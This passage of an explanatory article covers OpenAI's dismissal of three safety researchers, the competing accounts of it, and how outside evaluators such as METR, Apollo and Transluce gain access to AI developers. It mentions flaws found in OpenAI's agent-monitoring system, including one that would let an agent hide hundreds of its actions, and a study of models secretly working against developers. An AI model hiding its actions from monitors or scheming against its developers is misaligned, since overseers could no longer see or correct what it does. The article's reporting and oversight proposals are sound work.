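On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They denied having been The Information's source, and said they had acted within the company's working norms and in discussion with directors and senior executives. Their main worry was that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, a request that thezvi expects to be a key early test of the company.

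OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express prints in full. They wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that the company forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. They praised the three researchers' work and agreed that the whole industry must keep models open to monitoring. The company also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it didn't link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR.

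| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information | All three broke clear policies on handling it | They never shared confidential information outside the company |
| The leak to The Information | The statement of 9 October doesn't mention it | They were not the source |
| Signal | Staff had no approval to use it, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
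| The executive's inbox | The company had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI gave Wang access for recruiting; she asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |
| Safety advocacy | It played no part | Balesni says they put safety above the company's near-term interest |

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the post in which Balesni made the claim in the last row. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to The Information and says he never shares such information with reporters.

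#### What the evidence supports

Both sides agree that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that Korbak talked to Greenblatt on Signal, and that Wang opened an email meant for somebody else. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what the further breach was. The researchers haven't shown what the deleted messages said, and perhaps nobody can. Records of Balesni's authorisation and of Wang's requests to the IT department may well exist, but they would probably be on OpenAI's systems.

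Wiblin thinks three weak and different reasons, given at the same hour, suggest a pretext. But a leak inquiry that searched three people's records and found a different problem in each might also produce such reasons. OpenAI's tolerance of open criticism counts somewhat in its favour. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and a day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he could say so. Neither post is known to have got its author into trouble. OpenAI dismissed both of them three weeks later, though, so it could have grown tired of the two.

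OpenAI may be vague for innocent reasons, such as protecting its former staff's privacy or avoiding a lawsuit, or for tactical ones. In 2024 it told Aschenbrenner exactly which document had got him fired, and thezvi observes that this made OpenAI look worse. An employer that had learned from this would be vague whether its evidence was strong or weak, so outsiders can infer very little from the vagueness.

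OpenAI and the three researchers quite possibly disagreed in good faith about whether the three had broken its rules. Balesni has said that part of him hopes what happened was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible whoever is right, because an employee who can't find out what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it. By late October the company still hadn't published details of the alleged violations.

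### Letting outsiders in

An employee takes less risk in talking to an outsider the company has invited. Developers have let outsiders test their models for years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that METR, Apollo Research and others had received early versions of o3 before its release. But an outsider with access only to the model can't find out what the staff already know about it.

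After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days, but the company later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There were so many logs that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

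OpenAI staff had also disagreed about the scope of this work. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing its intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. Both concerns were reasonable, and six days was a compromise that left the investigators dependent on tools they didn't trust much.

In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.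 The company could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the two groups couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this when The Straits Times published *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

#### The pledges and what followed

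In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the company for a long period with much the same access as staff. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which contains a looser commitment.

Anthropic was the first to start giving outside evaluators employee-level access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun doing so with a team from METR. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that trusted evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the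 same systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is currently in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

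OpenAI set out its first agreements, with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will monitor training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

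| Arrangement | What the outsiders may see | What they may publish | Whom they may talk to |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code and documents, under escort | A broad summary, without independently disclosing redactions | Some technical staff |
| METR at Anthropic, since October | Nearly what a risk-assessment team sees, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its own findings, with narrow redactions that it may question in public | Staff, who should share information except in the barred categories |
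| Apollo at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it may explain | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected tests | Its own report, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |

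OpenAI's first phase falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. METR's task is narrower than the one it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

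OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. The November agreements improve on six days of visits, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

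### What an arrangement has to settle

The hardest argument about access is over information that is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Anthropic bars METR from seeing model architecture because it considers the risk of a leak too high. But Balesni was worried about architecture, because a new design can make a model's reasoning harder to read. An evaluator can partly work around this restriction by measuring how much of the reasoning is still readable, without learning how the design works. That would reveal a problem in a finished model, but probably not in one the company is still planning.

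The companies' fear of leaks is at least partly justified. Evaluators work with several competing developers and sometimes change jobs, and intruders may target them too. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

An evaluator needs the right to say in its published report that a company has removed something, even if it can't say what. Otherwise readers can't tell a clean report from a heavily edited one. Apollo and Transluce both have a version of this right, and Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the public has no other way to learn about those models. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems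 before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole, provided the delay has an end date.

If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation. This defeats the purpose of a confidential conversation, because the employee has to identify herself to her employer before she can explain what is wrong. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would largely solve this problem. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of a public report, and Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

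### Why a vague rule fails both sides

Suppose Halden invites an evaluator in, and its only instruction to staff is to avoid sharing "sensitive information" outside "established procedures". Ines's table is sensitive, but it is also the kind of result the evaluator is there to find. A cautious employee would say nothing, while a less cautious one would talk without knowing whether the company would later decide that she had broken the rule.

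Such a rule also makes it harder to catch people who do leak. Imagine that 100 employees deal with the evaluator and two of them pass on trade secrets. Nobody has told them which messaging app to use, so 40 of the 98 honest employees sometimes use a private one, as do both leakers. An investigator who treats private messages as a sign of guilt would have 42 suspects, only two of them guilty. If Halden supplied an approved app and explained the rule, perhaps only three honest employees would still use a private one, leaving five suspects, including the two leakers. The leakers might switch to the approved app too, but then there would be a record of what they sent.

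A clear rule would list what staff may share with an evaluator (test results, incident records, the company's safety arguments) and what they may not (weights, credentials, the details of unreleased training methods). It would name the approved app and someone who can answer questions about doubtful cases within a day. Anthropic's instruction that staff should share information with METR except in listed categories is close to this. The company should put any authorisation in writing and give the employee a copy, so that nobody has to rely on memory in a dispute.

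An approved app creates a record that an employer could use to identify a critic, so the same rule should let any employee speak privately to the evaluator about a suspected danger, without telling the company first, as long as she stays within the permitted categories. Ines could then show the evaluator her table before the release, and the evaluator could ask for the full test logs without naming her. Halden would keep its training methods secret, and if she handed those over too, both she and the company would know she had broken the rule.
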